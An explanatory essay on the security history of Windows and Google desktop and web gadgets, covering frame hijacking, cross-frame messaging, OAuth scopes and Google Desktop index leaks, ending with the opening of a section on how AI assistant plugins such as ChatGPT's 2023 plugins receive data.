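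Microsoft's decision to disable all gadgets reflected how little they mattered to the company as well as their security flaws, so it may not show that Microsoft privately blamed the platform. Microsoft was already retiring gadgets when it published the advisory. Windows 8 was about to replace them, and Microsoft explained the closure in its blog post partly by saying that time was "running out" for gadgets and that developers were moving to the new Windows Store. Gadgets had never been particularly popular, according to bit-tech's *Microsoft kills Sidebar, Gadgets over security concerns* (2012). With a public talk about their weaknesses only weeks away, disabling them all was quick and took little effort. If gadgets had been central to Windows 8, Microsoft might have repaired or blocked them one at a time.

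Microsoft later put more of the blame on the platform than it had in the advisory. Its note for developers about Windows 8, *Desktop gadgets removed*, states that platform vulnerabilities meant "even benign Gadgets could be exploited", and its support site also blamed the platform. But both statements justified a decision Microsoft had already made, and neither identifies a specific flaw in the platform.

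A change to the advisory slightly supports the opposite view. The original text, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Urging Customers To Disable Windows Gadgets*, referred to code execution "by the Windows Sidebar when running insecure Gadgets". In July 2013 Microsoft replaced this with a reference to attacks that use gadgets to execute code, which puts less emphasis on the Sidebar. Microsoft called the change informational, and it is too small to settle the question. Because Microsoft's emphasis shifted between the gadgets and the platform over the years, the flaws themselves are better evidence than its wording.

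### The same mistakes with fewer permissions

If Windows had allowed Feed Headlines only to contact websites, a malicious headline could still have displayed a false story, linked to a fraudulent site or sent a stranger the user's list of feeds. It could not have opened the user's documents or started a program. The weather flaw would have mattered even less if that gadget had been limited to one weather service, because an attacker who could tamper with the user's connection could already falsify the forecast and would have gained little more.

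Contacts is a harder case because it needed to read the user's address book. An attacker who got script into it could have read private information whatever other limits were in place. But a gadget that displays contacts stored on the computer has little need for internet access, and without it the script would have had no direct way to send the addresses to anyone.

By this test, the faulty code explains how attackers could get in, and the permissions explain most of the harm they could then do. Microsoft was right that the gadgets contained mistakes, and fixing them removed the known vulnerabilities. But it would have had to keep fixing every gadget on every user's desktop, including those their developers had stopped maintaining. Faulty code can't explain the harm done by a gadget written to be malicious, because that gadget works as its author intended. Narrower permissions would have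 helped there too, though a malicious gadget could still have misused whatever access it had.

The test assumes that the sandbox would have worked, and sandboxes have flaws of their own. Even so, an attacker would then have needed a second flaw, in code that Microsoft maintained and could fix once for everybody. That would have been better than relying on thousands of separate developers.

Gadgets deserved less trust than most desktop programs, even though they had no more power. In 2007, a flaw in a word processor or music player could also give an attacker everything in the user's account, which makes Microsoft's decision easier to understand. But a gadget had a small job, was often written by an amateur, and fetched text from the internet all day, passing it to an engine that could run it as script. Microsoft was already treating that combination with suspicion in Internet Explorer.

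### What replaced gadgets

Windows 8 replaced gadgets with Windows Store apps and live tiles, which were panels on the Start screen that showed news or weather without the user opening an app. Microsoft removed the gadgets but kept their programming interface so that older software would not crash when it tried to install one. The installation would appear to succeed, but the gadget would never run.

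The live tiles and Store apps that replaced gadgets were more restricted. A live tile displayed text and pictures in layouts that Microsoft had defined, and it could not run a developer's script on the Start screen. Store apps ran in a sandbox. Each app's manifest had to list the capabilities it needed, such as access to the internet or the user's pictures folder, and Windows blocked the rest. To open a file elsewhere, an app generally had to let the user pick it in a window that Windows controlled.

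Developers could still write these apps in HTML and script, so gadgets had not needed full trust just because they used web code. Users did lose some convenience, since apps could not freely access their files as gadgets could and did not sit on the desktop beside their other work. Microsoft told former gadget users that apps "do more, and are more secure", and the security claim was reasonable as a description of the design. Developers now had to provide, in an app's manifest, much the same information that Brown had wanted from gadgets in 2007.

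## Google's web gadgets: whether separate frames kept data apart

Google's web gadgets had some of the isolation that Windows gadgets lacked. They ran inside the browser, so they could not open the user's documents or start programs. Most also ran in frames, which are rectangles on a web page that each display a different page with its own address and scripts. The data at risk was whatever else the browser held, such as the email in a neighbouring gadget or the Google account the user had signed in to. Frames generally stopped gadgets from reading this data directly, but in several browsers one gadget could replace another with a fake, and the user could not see the difference.

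### Framed and inlined gadgets

A developer wrote a gadget as a single file and could host it on any web server. According to *Where do widgets come from*, a post on a gadget developer's blog, an iGoogle page consisted of the addresses of these files, along with the user's layout and settings. Google usually fetched each file, kept a copy, wrapped it in its own HTML and served the result in a frame from gmodules.com, a domain separate from google.com.

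The separate domain was the main protection. Under the same-origin policy and a similar rule for cookies, a script from gmodules.com could not read the user's google.com pages or sign-in cookies. Google also gave each gadget on a page its own numbered host name, such as 50.gmodules.com, so a weather gadget could not read the messages in the mail gadget beside it. Some developers served the framed page from their own servers instead, where their own domain name kept it separate.

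Inlined gadgets had none of this protection, because Google put their code directly into the iGoogle page. They could easily exchange data, read whatever another inlined gadget stored in the page's shared memory, and even change the Google logo. If a user entered a Gmail password in one inlined gadget, another could copy it and send it elsewhere.

Google protected other people's pages from inlined gadgets before it protected its own. When it let website owners embed gadgets in October 2006, it excluded inlined ones. Sah (2006) wrote in *Google Gadgets News* that this was so gadgets could not modify the owners' pages, "for obvious reasons". Google's own home page kept accepting new inlined gadgets for another year. 6abc, a Philadelphia television station, later reported that Google said nobody had created a new inlined gadget since November 2007 and that developers could no longer change the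 old ones.

The old gadgets kept running, with what Google described as access to user account information. Google froze their files, which stopped developers from editing a trusted gadget into a malicious one. But a gadget's file could load more scripts from the developer's server, and it is unclear whether Google froze those too.

Gadgets could share a page more safely if developers wrote them in a restricted language that left out the dangerous features of ordinary web code, as Facebook required. Barth and colleagues thought such languages were promising but often awkward to program in, and they expected frames to remain common.

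### What Hansen and Stracener demonstrated

In August 2008, Robert Hansen, head of the consultancy SecTheory, and Tom Stracener, an analyst at the security company Cenzic, presented several attacks on Google gadgets at the Black Hat conference. Shkatov and Kohlenberg addressed the security of Windows gadgets at the same conference four years later.

SC Media's *BLACK HAT* describes a demonstration in which a victim opened the Google home page and was immediately sent to an imitation of the Gmail login page. The same-origin policy did not prevent this, because browsers let a framed page send the whole window to a new address without reading anything in it. The address bar would show the change, but many people ignore it. *Frame busting gadgets*, another post on the developer's blog, includes a working gadget that replaced iGoogle in the same way. It still calls frames "about as good as it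 gets" in the browsers of the time.

Hansen and Stracener also used a gadget to read a person's Google searches as they made them. *Get Ready For Google Gadget Malware* (Claburn, 2008) suggests a likely method, in which a gadget signs the victim in to an account without their knowledge. If the account belonged to the attacker, Google would save the victim's searches where the attacker could see them. This is a form of cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send an unintended request to another. The same-origin policy generally stops a script from reading the reply, but it doesn't stop every such request, so moving gadgets to a separate domain would not have helped much. However, Hansen says in Neowin's *Google Gadgets an Open Door for Attack* that attackers could read the search history only "in some specific circumstances".

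There is less evidence of gadgets stealing data from other gadgets. The journalist William Jackson (2008), in *Analyst*, reports that Hansen had developed one that did. Stracener and Hansen claim in their slides that gadgets could take one another's cookies and data and alter one another's content. They give the addresses of two gadgets on different numbered subdomains, but don't explain how data crossed between them. Google's numbered subdomains failed if a framed gadget could read another on a different subdomain, but not if the attack needed an inlined gadget or a fake login form, which were outside the protection they offered.

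A malicious gadget first had to get onto the victim's page. The victim might add it by choice, or a criminal might break into one of the hundreds of sites that hosted legitimate gadgets and change the file there. Stracener told Datamation that an attacker could also "silently add a gadget" to the page of any signed-in user who visited a site the attacker controlled. Getting people to load an attacker's page was cheap. Barth and colleagues had once paid $30 to show an advertisement more than 50,000 times, and each display ran their code in the viewer's browser. The silent method was arguably the most troubling claim in the talk, because a user who never chose a gadget can hardly have accepted its risks.

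### Google's reply

Google had already rejected Hansen's central complaint that an attacker could run any script on gmodules.com. Its security team answered that this was "not a bug, but instead the expected behavior of this domain". Gadgets were supposed to run scripts, the team explained, and because they did so on gmodules.com, they could not steal Google's cookies. The team asked Hansen to let it know if the code ever ran on google.com itself.

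Stracener and Hansen replied that Google was assuming there was nothing worth attacking on gmodules.com. A criminal could also use the domain to host malware or fake login pages, which people would struggle to tell apart from the harmless gadgets there. They agreed that Google needed scripts but said it could have restricted them more.

They also attributed to Google the argument that gmodules.com does not look like a Google address, so a link to it would fool only people who would also have followed a link to some other strange site. That argument does not appear in the reply they quote. They answered it by asking whether Gmail looks like a Google domain, which isn't very convincing, since Gmail was famous and few people had heard of gmodules.com. A better answer would have been that a gadget on iGoogle appears under Google's own address, and the user never sees the address of the frame.

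Google's defence holds up on cookies. None of the published accounts of the talk describes a framed gadget reading a google.com cookie, and Hansen accepted that the separate domain stopped "two or three very specific attacks". But Google's reply addressed only those attacks. The talk showed that a gadget could also send people to a fake login page, which needs no cookies because the victim types in the password.

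Google told reporters that it regularly scanned all gadgets for malicious code, found it only in "very rare" cases and blacklisted those gadgets immediately. Hansen said there was "no moderation", which was wrong if Google's account was accurate. Hansen's other point, that a harmless gadget might later become malicious, was stronger. A scanner finds only code it can recognise as malicious, and the scripts a gadget loaded from elsewhere could change between scans.

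The speakers overstated some of the danger. The Mail & Guardian's *Google ‘gadgets’ called gateways for hackers* (2008) quotes Hansen calling the possibilities for exploitation "almost limitless", and reports that an attacker could control a victim's computer while iGoogle was open. A gadget in a frame could mislead the user and misuse the browser, but it could not take over the computer without a further flaw in the browser or another program. William Jackson reports that both speakers described their attacks as largely theoretical and that nobody had found malicious Google gadgets in circulation.

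Hansen and Stracener also disagreed somewhat about how Google responded to reports. Hansen complained that he had warned the company for years without result, while Stracener said that Google had fixed a flaw in its desktop gadgets in under four weeks. Google seems to have acted when it agreed that something was a flaw. It wrongly concluded that scripts on gmodules.com posed no problem because they could not reach Google's cookies.

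One audience member asked whether it was really up to Google to vet everything under its domain. Browser makers could also act, because some of the worst attacks depended on what browsers let one frame do to another, and they could change that for every gadget at once.

### One gadget replacing another

Browsers' same-origin policy controlled whether one frame could read or change another's contents. A separate rule controlled whether it could navigate the other frame, which means sending it to a new address. Browser makers did not document their navigation rules, so Barth and colleagues reverse engineered them and confirmed the results with the developers. Some of these rules were so loose that a malicious gadget could hijack its neighbours.

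A popular iGoogle gadget for reading Hotmail, which Microsoft neither supplied nor endorsed, asked for the user's password if they had not signed in to Hotmail. A malicious gadget on the same page could navigate the Hotmail gadget's frame to an identical form on the attacker's site. The form would appear in the usual box while the address bar still showed Google's address, and any password the user entered would go to the attacker. This attack did not violate the same-origin policy, because the malicious gadget never read anything from the Hotmail gadget.

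*Protecting Browsers from Frame Hijacking Attacks* (Barth and Jackson, 2007) presents a demonstration gadget that took over every other framed gadget on an iGoogle page. Inlined gadgets could not be taken over this way because they had no frame to navigate.

The weakness was known by 1999, when the researcher Georgi Guninski showed that a page in one window could replace the password box on Citibank's login page in another. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, responded in 2001 by letting a page navigate only frames in its own window. That was enough as long as trustworthy sites did not put malicious ones in their frames, but iGoogle invited third parties to supply frames for its page. By the time of the study, the main browsers followed four different policies on frame navigation.

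| Policy | What a frame could navigate | Default in |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Any other frame, even in another window | Internet Explorer 6, Safari 3 |
| Window | Any frame in the same window | Firefox 2 |
| Descendant | Frames inside it, at any depth | Internet Explorer 7 |
| Child | Only frames directly inside it | Opera 9 |

None of the main browsers was completely safe from hijacking, including the stricter ones. The Flash plug-in let a page get around Internet Explorer 7's policy, and a loophole in Opera reduced its protection to that of the window policy.

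Barth and colleagues recommended the descendant policy, although the child policy is stricter. They reasoned that a page can already draw over any frame it contains, including smaller frames nested inside that frame, so letting the page navigate those smaller frames gives it no new way to deceive the user. The descendant policy allows this. It blocks a gadget from navigating a neighbour's frame, which would let the gadget deceive the user by changing a part of the screen it could not otherwise draw on.

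The child policy would also stop a page from navigating a frame two levels down. This adds little security, because the page could cover that frame with a fake anyway, and it breaks some legitimate websites. A slightly weaker rule was more useful because browser makers would adopt it. Microsoft's developers had wanted the child policy as the default in Internet Explorer 6, but so many sites were incompatible with it that they shipped the permissive policy instead.

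Barth and colleagues made one adjustment for compatibility. They let a frame navigate any frame that another frame from its own origin could navigate, because frames from the same origin can already run scripts in each other.

Apple adopted the descendant policy in a security update in December 2007, and Mozilla adopted it for Firefox 3. Google's Chrome later used it too, the HTML 5 standard included it, and Adobe closed the gap in Flash. This was a success for isolation and required no changes to individual gadgets. But Google's design depended heavily on other companies, because giving every gadget its own domain could not stop Firefox 2 from letting one gadget replace another.

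IBM's SMash project had tried to detect unexpected navigation and warn the user without help from browser makers. It allowed each gadget 20 seconds to load before giving a warning, which was long enough for someone to type a password. A shorter wait would have caused false alarms on slow connections.

Under the new policy, a gadget could still redirect the entire window, as Hansen and Stracener's had done. Barth and colleagues listed this as an unsolved problem.

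### Sending messages between frames

Once frames were properly separate, gadgets that needed to cooperate had to send each other messages. Developers had already improvised a way to do this using navigation. A web address can end in a # followed by some text, called a fragment, which normally points to a place on the page. The browser does not reload the page if only the fragment changes, so one frame could write a short message into the fragment of another frame's address, and the receiving frame could check its own address for new messages.

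These messages were confidential, because the same-origin policy stopped other sites from reading the receiving frame's address. But any frame that could navigate the receiver could write to that address, so the receiver could not tell who had sent a message.

Microsoft's Windows Live Contacts gadget used this channel. A website that included the gadget could ask it to add or remove people from the user's contacts, and the gadget could send contact details back. To establish who was who, they exchanged random numbers:

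1. The website sent the gadget a random number and the website's own address.
2. The gadget sent that number back with a second number of its own.
3. The website returned the gadget's number along with its first message.

Knowing the Contacts gadget's secret number was meant to prove that a message came from the website. Barth and colleagues found that a malicious gadget on the same page could obtain this number. When the website opened a conversation with the malicious gadget, that gadget forwarded the opening message to Contacts. Contacts replied to the website with its secret number. The website mistook this for the malicious gadget's reply and sent the number to the malicious gadget, which could then pose as the website. Contacts did ask the user to confirm sensitive requests, but it displayed the website's name, so a user who trusted the site had good reason to agree.

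Gavin Lowe had found the same weakness in a well-known network protocol in the 1990s, and his fix worked here too. The second message now states who is replying, so the website can detect that Contacts has answered a message meant for someone else and end the exchange. Microsoft adopted the change within days.

A newer browser feature, postMessage, had the opposite weakness. The browser attached the sender's true origin to every message, so nobody could forge it. But it delivered the message to whatever page the target frame contained by then, so an attacker who navigated the frame at the right moment would receive a message intended for someone else. Even the child policy could not always prevent this, because an attacker could put a legitimate gadget inside a frame of their own, and the policy would then allow them to navigate it.

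Barth and colleagues proposed that the sender also specify the recipient's origin, so that the browser would deliver the message only if the frame still held a page from that origin. The HTML 5 group and the major browser makers accepted the proposal. Developers who used the feature properly now had a confidential, authenticated channel, though a careless developer could still turn the check off by addressing a message to any origin.

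### What Yelp paid for its map

Before such channels were ready, Yelp used the script version of Google's map because the framed version did not let it show a review when someone clicked on a restaurant. Yelp got a much better map, but it had to trust Google, which was in some ways a competitor, with all the authority that came with the script.

Barth, Jackson and Li, in *Attacks on JavaScript Mashup Communication*, tested whether a site could have the same map without trusting Google's script with the rest of its page. They put the script in a frame on an unrelated domain. A small library on the main page converted each request, such as adding a marker, into a text message and sent it to the frame with postMessage. Google's code could still draw the map, but it could no longer alter the site's reviews or read its customers' information.

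This design made the map slower. The first version was 100% slower than the ordinary map at creating a map and adding 100 markers. Sending requests in batches and processing messages with faster software cut the slowdown to 60%, or about 1.2 seconds compared with 0.8 for Google's version. Developers also had to change some of their code. For example, a site that asked for the centre of the map now had to wait for a message with the answer. The site still had to trust the small library, but that was far easier to check than all of Google's map software.

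They also restricted messages to plain values such as text and numbers, because passing more complex JavaScript objects gave a malicious recipient ways to trick the sender into misusing its own privileges (a confused deputy attack). So a map could offer most of its usefulness with very little trust, and an extra half-second was a reasonable tradeoff.

### Gadgets that read account data

Separate frames could not protect private data from a gadget that needed that data to work. The Hotmail gadget had asked users for their password, which potentially gave it access to the whole account. In 2008 Google added OAuth to its gadget platform so a gadget could get some of a user's data without the password.

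*Creating a Google Data Gadget* (Bidelman, 2008) explains the process with a gadget for Blogger, Google's blogging service. The gadget's first request for the user's data fails, and the gadget displays a sign-in link. The link opens Google's approval page in a separate window, where the user grants or refuses access. If the user grants it, the gadget repeats the request and receives the data. *OAuth for gadgets* (Eaton, 2008) gives an example of a question that might appear on the approval page, "Can gadget X on iGoogle view your gmail contacts?"

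The separate window was an improvement because it could show its own address. A careful user could check that the page belonged to Google before entering a password, which was impossible with a form inside a gadget's frame. The gadget also never held the token that represented the user's permission. OpenSocial's *OAuth use cases* describes an intermediary, the OAuth Proxy, that stored the tokens and signed the requests. Google ran this proxy for iGoogle.

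Each gadget's file listed the scopes it required, and Google limited its access to those. A gadget that needed both Blogger and Calendar had to request both. Windows gadgets had no comparable system. Plugins for AI assistants use much the same arrangement today, often with a later version of the same standard.

The scopes were broad, however. In Bidelman's example, a single scope for Blogger let the gadget list the user's blogs and publish new posts. A gadget that only needed the list would apparently have had to request permission to publish too. Access also lasted until the user revoked it, so a gadget that someone tried once and forgot kept its permission. If a criminal later broke into the site that hosted the gadget's file and altered it, the altered gadget could presumably have used that permission too.

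Approval could also go to the wrong gadget. Apache Shindig, an open-source version of the gadget platform, had to guard against a flaw in OAuth that let an attacker start the approval process and get someone else to finish it. According to Shindig's design document, without a further check, a user could approve a trustworthy gadget and a malicious one could get the access. The developers prevented this by checking that the approval returned to the domain of the gadget that had requested it. This check relied on each gadget having its own domain, which was the separation Google had introduced for frames.

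OAuth also made it easier to combine data from different companies. Google's *OAuth for Secure Mashups* (2008) announced iGoogle gadgets that displayed AOL and MySpace mailboxes, and suggested that a developer could combine a user's Gmail address book and MySpace friend list in one gadget. The user would have to approve access to each service, but once both lists were in the gadget, the same-origin policy no longer separated them, and the scopes did not control where the gadget sent them. Gadgets routinely contacted outside servers, so a dishonest developer could have collected both lists without breaking out of the frame or exceeding the permissions the user had granted.

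## Google Desktop: local files joined to a web page

Google's web gadgets could reach only what the browser held or the user had approved. Google Desktop, by contrast, indexed much of what was on a person's computer and showed extracts from that index on the same page as public web results. Google took care to keep outsiders away from the index, but two groups of researchers found ways in, one in 2004 and the other just over two years later. Both used the connection between the private index and the public page.

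### What the index held

*Overtaking Google Desktop* (Amit, Allan and Sharabani, 2007), a white paper from the security company Watchfire, lists Office documents, media files, zipped archives, email, chats and visited web pages among the items Google Desktop indexed. By default, the program left out password-protected documents and encrypted web pages. It kept its own copies of what the user wrote, read and browsed, so someone who deleted an email could still find it there, as could anyone else who got into the index. A Google executive once called the program "the photographic memory of your computer", according to the Associated Press article *Google Shuts Hole in Desktop Product* (2007).

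The index could expose one user's files to another even without an attack. The early version ran with administrator rights and indexed every file on the machine, regardless of owner. Google had designed it for single-user computers, but families and offices often share computers. Nielson, Fogarty and Wallach, whose paper *Attacks on Local Searching Tools* (2011) describes research they did at Rice University in 2004, thought this behaviour plainly unacceptable on a shared machine.

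Users searched the index through their browser. Google Desktop ran a small web server on the user's computer, and its pages looked almost the same as Google's. An optional feature also added local results to ordinary Google searches. Someone who searched google.com for a hotel might see a booking confirmation from their email, with a snippet of 30 to 60 characters from the message, just above the hotel's website.

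Google Desktop intercepted the results page as it arrived from Google's servers and inserted these local results before the browser displayed it. Nielson and colleagues recorded the network traffic during searches and confirmed that no local data left the computer. Google had promised that the program would not make the computer's contents accessible to Google, and in this respect it kept its promise. But the finished page contained both private and public text, so anything that could read the page could read both. An AI assistant's conversation combines them in the same way when it draws on both files and websites.

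### The snippet leak of 2004

Google's first protection was that the local server accepted only connections addressed to the local machine, so no one elsewhere on the internet could query it. Nielson and colleagues admired this design. Their attacks did not need to defeat it because they targeted the combined results page rather than the server.

The researchers first worked out what made Google Desktop insert local results. In one experiment, they typed a new search into the browser but arranged for it to receive a results page saved from a different search. Google Desktop added local matches for the new search, so it was taking the search terms from the outgoing request and ignoring the content of the reply. In another, they sent a search from a short program they had written instead of a browser, and local results still came back. Google Desktop was monitoring the computer's network connections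 for anything that looked like a Google search, and it did not check which program had made the request.

A Java applet, a small program that a web page could run inside the browser, could exploit this. Applets ran in a sandbox that stopped them from reading files or contacting any server except the one they came from. But a hostile applet could contact its own server in a way that Google Desktop mistook for a Google search. Google Desktop then inserted local results into the reply, and the applet could read them and send them to the attacker. The victim only had to open a web page. The attacker could keep searching for as long as the browser was open, and could use the results of one search to choose the terms for the next.

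The other attack required access to the victim's network traffic, for example over a café's shared wireless internet. The attacker could then alter Google's page on its way to the victim and add a script that read the local results. Nielson and colleagues built a version of this with a laptop. Their script copied the private snippets to the bottom of the page, which showed that an injected script could read them.

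Both attacks worked without breaking the Java sandbox or the local server. The sandbox was safe as long as nothing else on the computer added private data to an applet's network traffic, and Google Desktop's feature was safe as long as only a trusted browser made the searches. Nielson and colleagues called this a composition attack. They observed that a designer has to consider every possible combination of features, because an attacker needs only one that fails.

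CRN's *Google Desktop Search Bug Fixed* reported that Google learned of the flaw in November 2004. The repaired version was dated December 10. Ten days later, in *Google Desktop Search security*, Bhatla (2004) thanked the researchers on Google's behalf for finding a "small flaw" and wrote that, to Google's knowledge, nobody had been affected. Nielson and colleagues called the flaws serious, which seems the better description. Each snippet was small, but an attacker who could search repeatedly could collect many of them, and a single snippet might reveal a password if the victim kept a file of them.

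They had considered several repairs. Google could remove the snippets and list only file names, or stop combining the results altogether. It could also display the snippets as pictures, which would prevent scripts from reading them but would also block the screen readers that blind people use. Google instead put the local results in a separate frame supplied by the local server. The frame had a different origin from the surrounding google.com page, so the same-origin policy kept scripts on that page from reading it, much as it isolated most of Google's web gadgets.

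Nielson and colleagues believed that the frame stopped both attacks, but noted that the product's security now depended on the same-origin policy. A cross-site scripting flaw in the local server would bypass that policy by letting an attacker's script run as part of the server's own pages. They saw no opportunity for such an attack, but Watchfire later found one.

### How Watchfire defeated two protections

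By the time Watchfire examined Google Desktop, the local server had a second protection. During installation, the program generated a random 512-bit key, far too long to guess. It used the key to compute a signature for each of its pages, and the server refused any request without the right signature. A signature from one computer did not work on another. A hostile website could make a visitor's browser send a request to the local server, which would accept the connection because it came from the same machine, but the website could not supply the right signature.

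The search page weakened this scheme. A user could type any words into the search box, so Google could not compute a signature in advance for every search, and one signature had to work for all of them. Google Desktop also inserted a link into google.com's results pages that opened the same search on the local server, and the link's address included the signature. Users could switch off the local snippets, but at the time they could not switch off the link.

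Amit and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this through two programming mistakes. The first was a cross-site scripting flaw on google.com. A script that an attacker injected there could read Google's results pages, including the link that Google Desktop had added, and obtain the signature. The second mistake was in Google Desktop itself. Users could limit a search to a folder, and the program repeated the folder name on its results page without checking it for scripts. With the signature, an attacker could send the local server a search with a script in the folder name. The script then ran as part of Google Desktop's own pages, where it could read the index.

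The boundary between the private program and the public website failed. The same-origin policy still worked, since the link was part of a google.com page and scripts on that page were allowed to read it. The server's check on connections also worked, because the request came from the user's computer. Google Desktop itself had written its secret into a page it did not control. Putting local results in a frame would have hidden them but still left the link exposed. Amit and colleagues also write that a flaw on google.com could expose the snippets. The frame used in 2004 should have prevented that, so Google may have changed the design before they wrote.

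The attack could also persist, because Google Desktop stored the most recent folder limits and included them, hidden, on every page of search results. The attacker's script therefore ran again each time the user searched, even after switching to another browser. The attack left no suspicious program on the disk, and Watchfire expected antivirus software and firewalls to miss it.

### How serious the flaw was

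The 2004 flaw had exposed only snippets, but an attacker who exploited this one could do whatever Google Desktop could do. That included searching and viewing files, sending data out and starting programs already on the computer, according to *Google Desktop vulnerable to cross-site scripting* (Giobbi, 2007), a note for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws. Watchfire went further and described full control of the system.

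Giobbi added that nobody could exploit the flaw in Google Desktop remotely without a second vulnerability. The note gives a severity score of 0.52 but no scale, so it is hard to interpret. Needing a second flaw was an obstacle, but perhaps not a large one. Amit and colleagues reported "numerous" cross-site scripting flaws in Google's sites and applications over the previous year, and any one on google.com would have been enough. The Associated Press reported that roughly 80% of web applications had this kind of flaw.

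Watchfire found the flaw in late 2006, reported it to Google on January 4, 2007, and received confirmation of a fix on February 1. The public learned of it on February 21. Sutherland (2007), in *Google Fixes Dangerous Desktop Flaw*, wrote that users had been exposed for nearly a month, which matches the 28 days between the report and the confirmed fix. But the exposure must have lasted longer, because the flaw already existed in late 2006.

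Google told reporters that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. This is only moderately reassuring, because the attack was designed to go unnoticed and took place on users' own computers. The flaw was easier to fix than one in a Windows gadget would have been, because Google had written the faulty code and could update the program automatically. Microsoft could not correct mistakes in gadgets that other people had written.

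Mike Weider, Watchfire's founder, saw "a high potential for this to happen again" as long as Google connected desktop data to the web. Google's spokesman, Barry Schnitt, replied that the company had added another layer of security checks, which would also block future attacks by the same route. Both could be right. The checks may well have stopped this kind of attack, but Google kept the connection between desktop data and the web, and the two findings had involved different mistakes in it.

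### Copies on Google's servers

In February 2006, a year before the Watchfire flaw became public, Google introduced Search Across Computers, which let a person search the contents of one computer from another, such as an office machine from home. To do this, Google Desktop copied the indexed files to Google's servers. In the product's privacy policy, Google (2006) described the feature as optional and promised to treat the contents as personal information. If the user later uninstalled the program or closed their Google account, the copies could remain on the servers for up to 30 days.

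The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, urged people not to use the feature. Its main objection, set out in *Consumers Should Not Use New Google Desktop*, was legal. The US government would need a search warrant to take documents from someone's home, but under a 1986 law on electronic communications, it could demand the copies from Google with only a subpoena, which is easier to get. In many cases, the owner would not find out in time to object. An opponent in a lawsuit, such as a spouse or business rival, might also try to get the files from Google. The EFF also warned that a criminal with a person's Google password might now be able to get their documents.

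Google's answer, in effect, was that users had to turn the feature on. They could also exclude particular files. But the EFF expected that most people would not configure it carefully, and that Google could then end up with their tax returns, love letters and medical records. The University of Rochester's *Google Desktop Warning* also cautioned users there that they might send copies without realising it. People who agreed to the feature would have understood that it made searching easier, but they were much less likely to know that moving a copy of a document changed its legal protection.

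This risk would have existed even with bug-free code and a perfect sandbox. According to Amit and colleagues, the 2007 attack made it possible to turn on features that the user had disabled and to search across computers. An attacker could therefore have overridden the user's choice that the privacy policy relied on.

### What desktop gadgets could reach

On Windows, Google Desktop's gadgets had much the same freedom as Microsoft's. They could read and write files, and Google let Windows-only gadgets include native libraries, which are compiled code. A gadget that used these libraries could generally do whatever other programs on the user's account could do.

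The same gadgets had less access on a Mac, where they ran inside Dashboard, Apple's host for small desktop programs. Dashboard let a gadget open files in its own package but not elsewhere on the disk. Google acknowledged to developers that this was "a departure from how gadgets work on Windows", but said most properly written gadgets would work on the Mac with few or no changes.

That is useful evidence about whether gadgets needed full trust. Microsoft's Teutsch had argued that gadgets, taken together, needed as much access as other software. If Google was right, most of its gadgets could do their jobs without free access to the user's files. Google was promoting a new product and gave no figures, and some gadgets had to be rewritten because they used Windows components. Still, Apple restricted every gadget on its system more tightly, and a large collection written for a more permissive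 host could apparently work within those restrictions.

Gadgets on Windows could also query Google Desktop's index and receive a notice whenever the program indexed something new. A component had to register before it could query the index, and Google's *Query API Developer Guide* explains that registration failed unless the user accepted. The instructions for GDAPI, an independent library for connecting Java programs to the index, also mention this confirmation.

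The guide describes two levels of access. Read-only access let a component search the index, and read-write access also let it delete items. Neither level restricted what the component could search. A developer could limit a query to files or to email, but the user could not grant access to files while withholding chats. A component could also switch off the filters that normally kept "secure content" out of the results. The index was valuable even to a gadget that could already read the disk, because it gathered email, chats and browsing history in one place, along with things the user had deleted.

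Programs could apparently search without registering. The guide tells developers they can get the local server's search address, including its signature, from the user's settings and send searches to it directly. It does not mention asking the user first. The signature thus kept websites out but was available to software already on the computer, presumably including any gadget that could read those settings.

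### Postcodes and favourite topics

Google Desktop 5.8 gave gadgets a more modest kind of personal information. Google's *Release Notes (5.8)* describe functions that returned the program's estimate of the user's US zip code and a list of the user's most popular topics. The 21 possible topics included sports and movies, but also health, finance and careers. Google intended the functions to help new gadgets start with suitable settings. For instance, a weather gadget could show the local forecast without asking where the user lived.

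A developer got access by adding one line to the gadget's manifest. It is less clear whether the user had to agree. The guide to searching the index mentions asking the user, but the release notes and Google's *Personalization API Developer Guide*, which covers an earlier part of the same system, do not. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* said that developers could not disable a general warning dialog, but did not explain what the dialog contained. A Windows user may therefore have seen a warning about the gadget without learning that it would receive this information.

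On Linux, at least some users did get a specific warning. In *Google Widgets*, a discussion on a forum for the KDE desktop, georgetoon (2010) copied out the message that appeared before a dictionary gadget was installed. It listed six permissions. One was "Accesses personalization data", and the others included reading and changing local files, using the network and running programs. The message had a single confirmation for the whole installation and a notice that Google had not tested the gadget's security. It probably came from Google's program for running its gadgets on Linux.

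A dictionary gadget that looks up words online needs network access and very little else. The forum user georgetoon had already installed a couple of such gadgets before asking whether they were safe. A forum administrator replied that the list of permissions was "quite high" but that the gadget was probably safe. georgetoon agreed, guessing that Google might show the same message for every third-party gadget. Google Desktop had asked for the user's permission, but the user could not accept the dictionary while denying it access to files, and had no good way to judge whether the list meant anything.

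On Windows, Google added the new functions without removing the broader permissions, so a gadget could have access to both the user's zip code and documents. Without those broader permissions, the functions would have been a good example of least privilege, since a zip code reveals much less than access to the user's documents.

### Why Google closed the product

Google ended Google Desktop in September 2011 with twelve days' notice. It said the product was meant to give people "instant access to their data, whether online or offline", and that they now had this access without Google Desktop. Google did not cite security as a reason, and it had fixed the Watchfire flaw more than four years earlier. By 2011, many people were choosing to keep on companies' servers the kinds of documents that the EFF had warned them in 2006 not to copy there.

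## What AI assistant plugins are allowed to reach

Google closed Desktop partly because people's documents had moved to online services, and AI assistants now reach many of those documents through plugins. A remote connector signs in to a service such as Google Drive with named permissions, called access scopes, which can cover everything a person has stored there. A local server runs on the user's own computer, usually with all of the user's rights. A skill is a folder of instructions for the model, sometimes with code. Local servers and skills don't normally come with named permissions.

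### ChatGPT's plugins of 2023

The first plugins for ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023, were ordinary web services with two files attached. One file, the manifest, gave the plugin's name, purpose and sign-in method. The other listed the requests the service could answer and the data each one needed. The code ran on the developer's server and received only what ChatGPT sent, so a plugin could not open files on the user's computer as a Windows gadget could.

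A plugin could still receive a lot of data, because its developer decided what to ask for and the model supplied it from the conversation. A developer could request the user's whole question when a few keywords would have been enough. The manifest also had two descriptions of the plugin, one for the user and one for the model. The travel site Kayak used the same sentence for both, but a developer could give the model a description that the user never saw.

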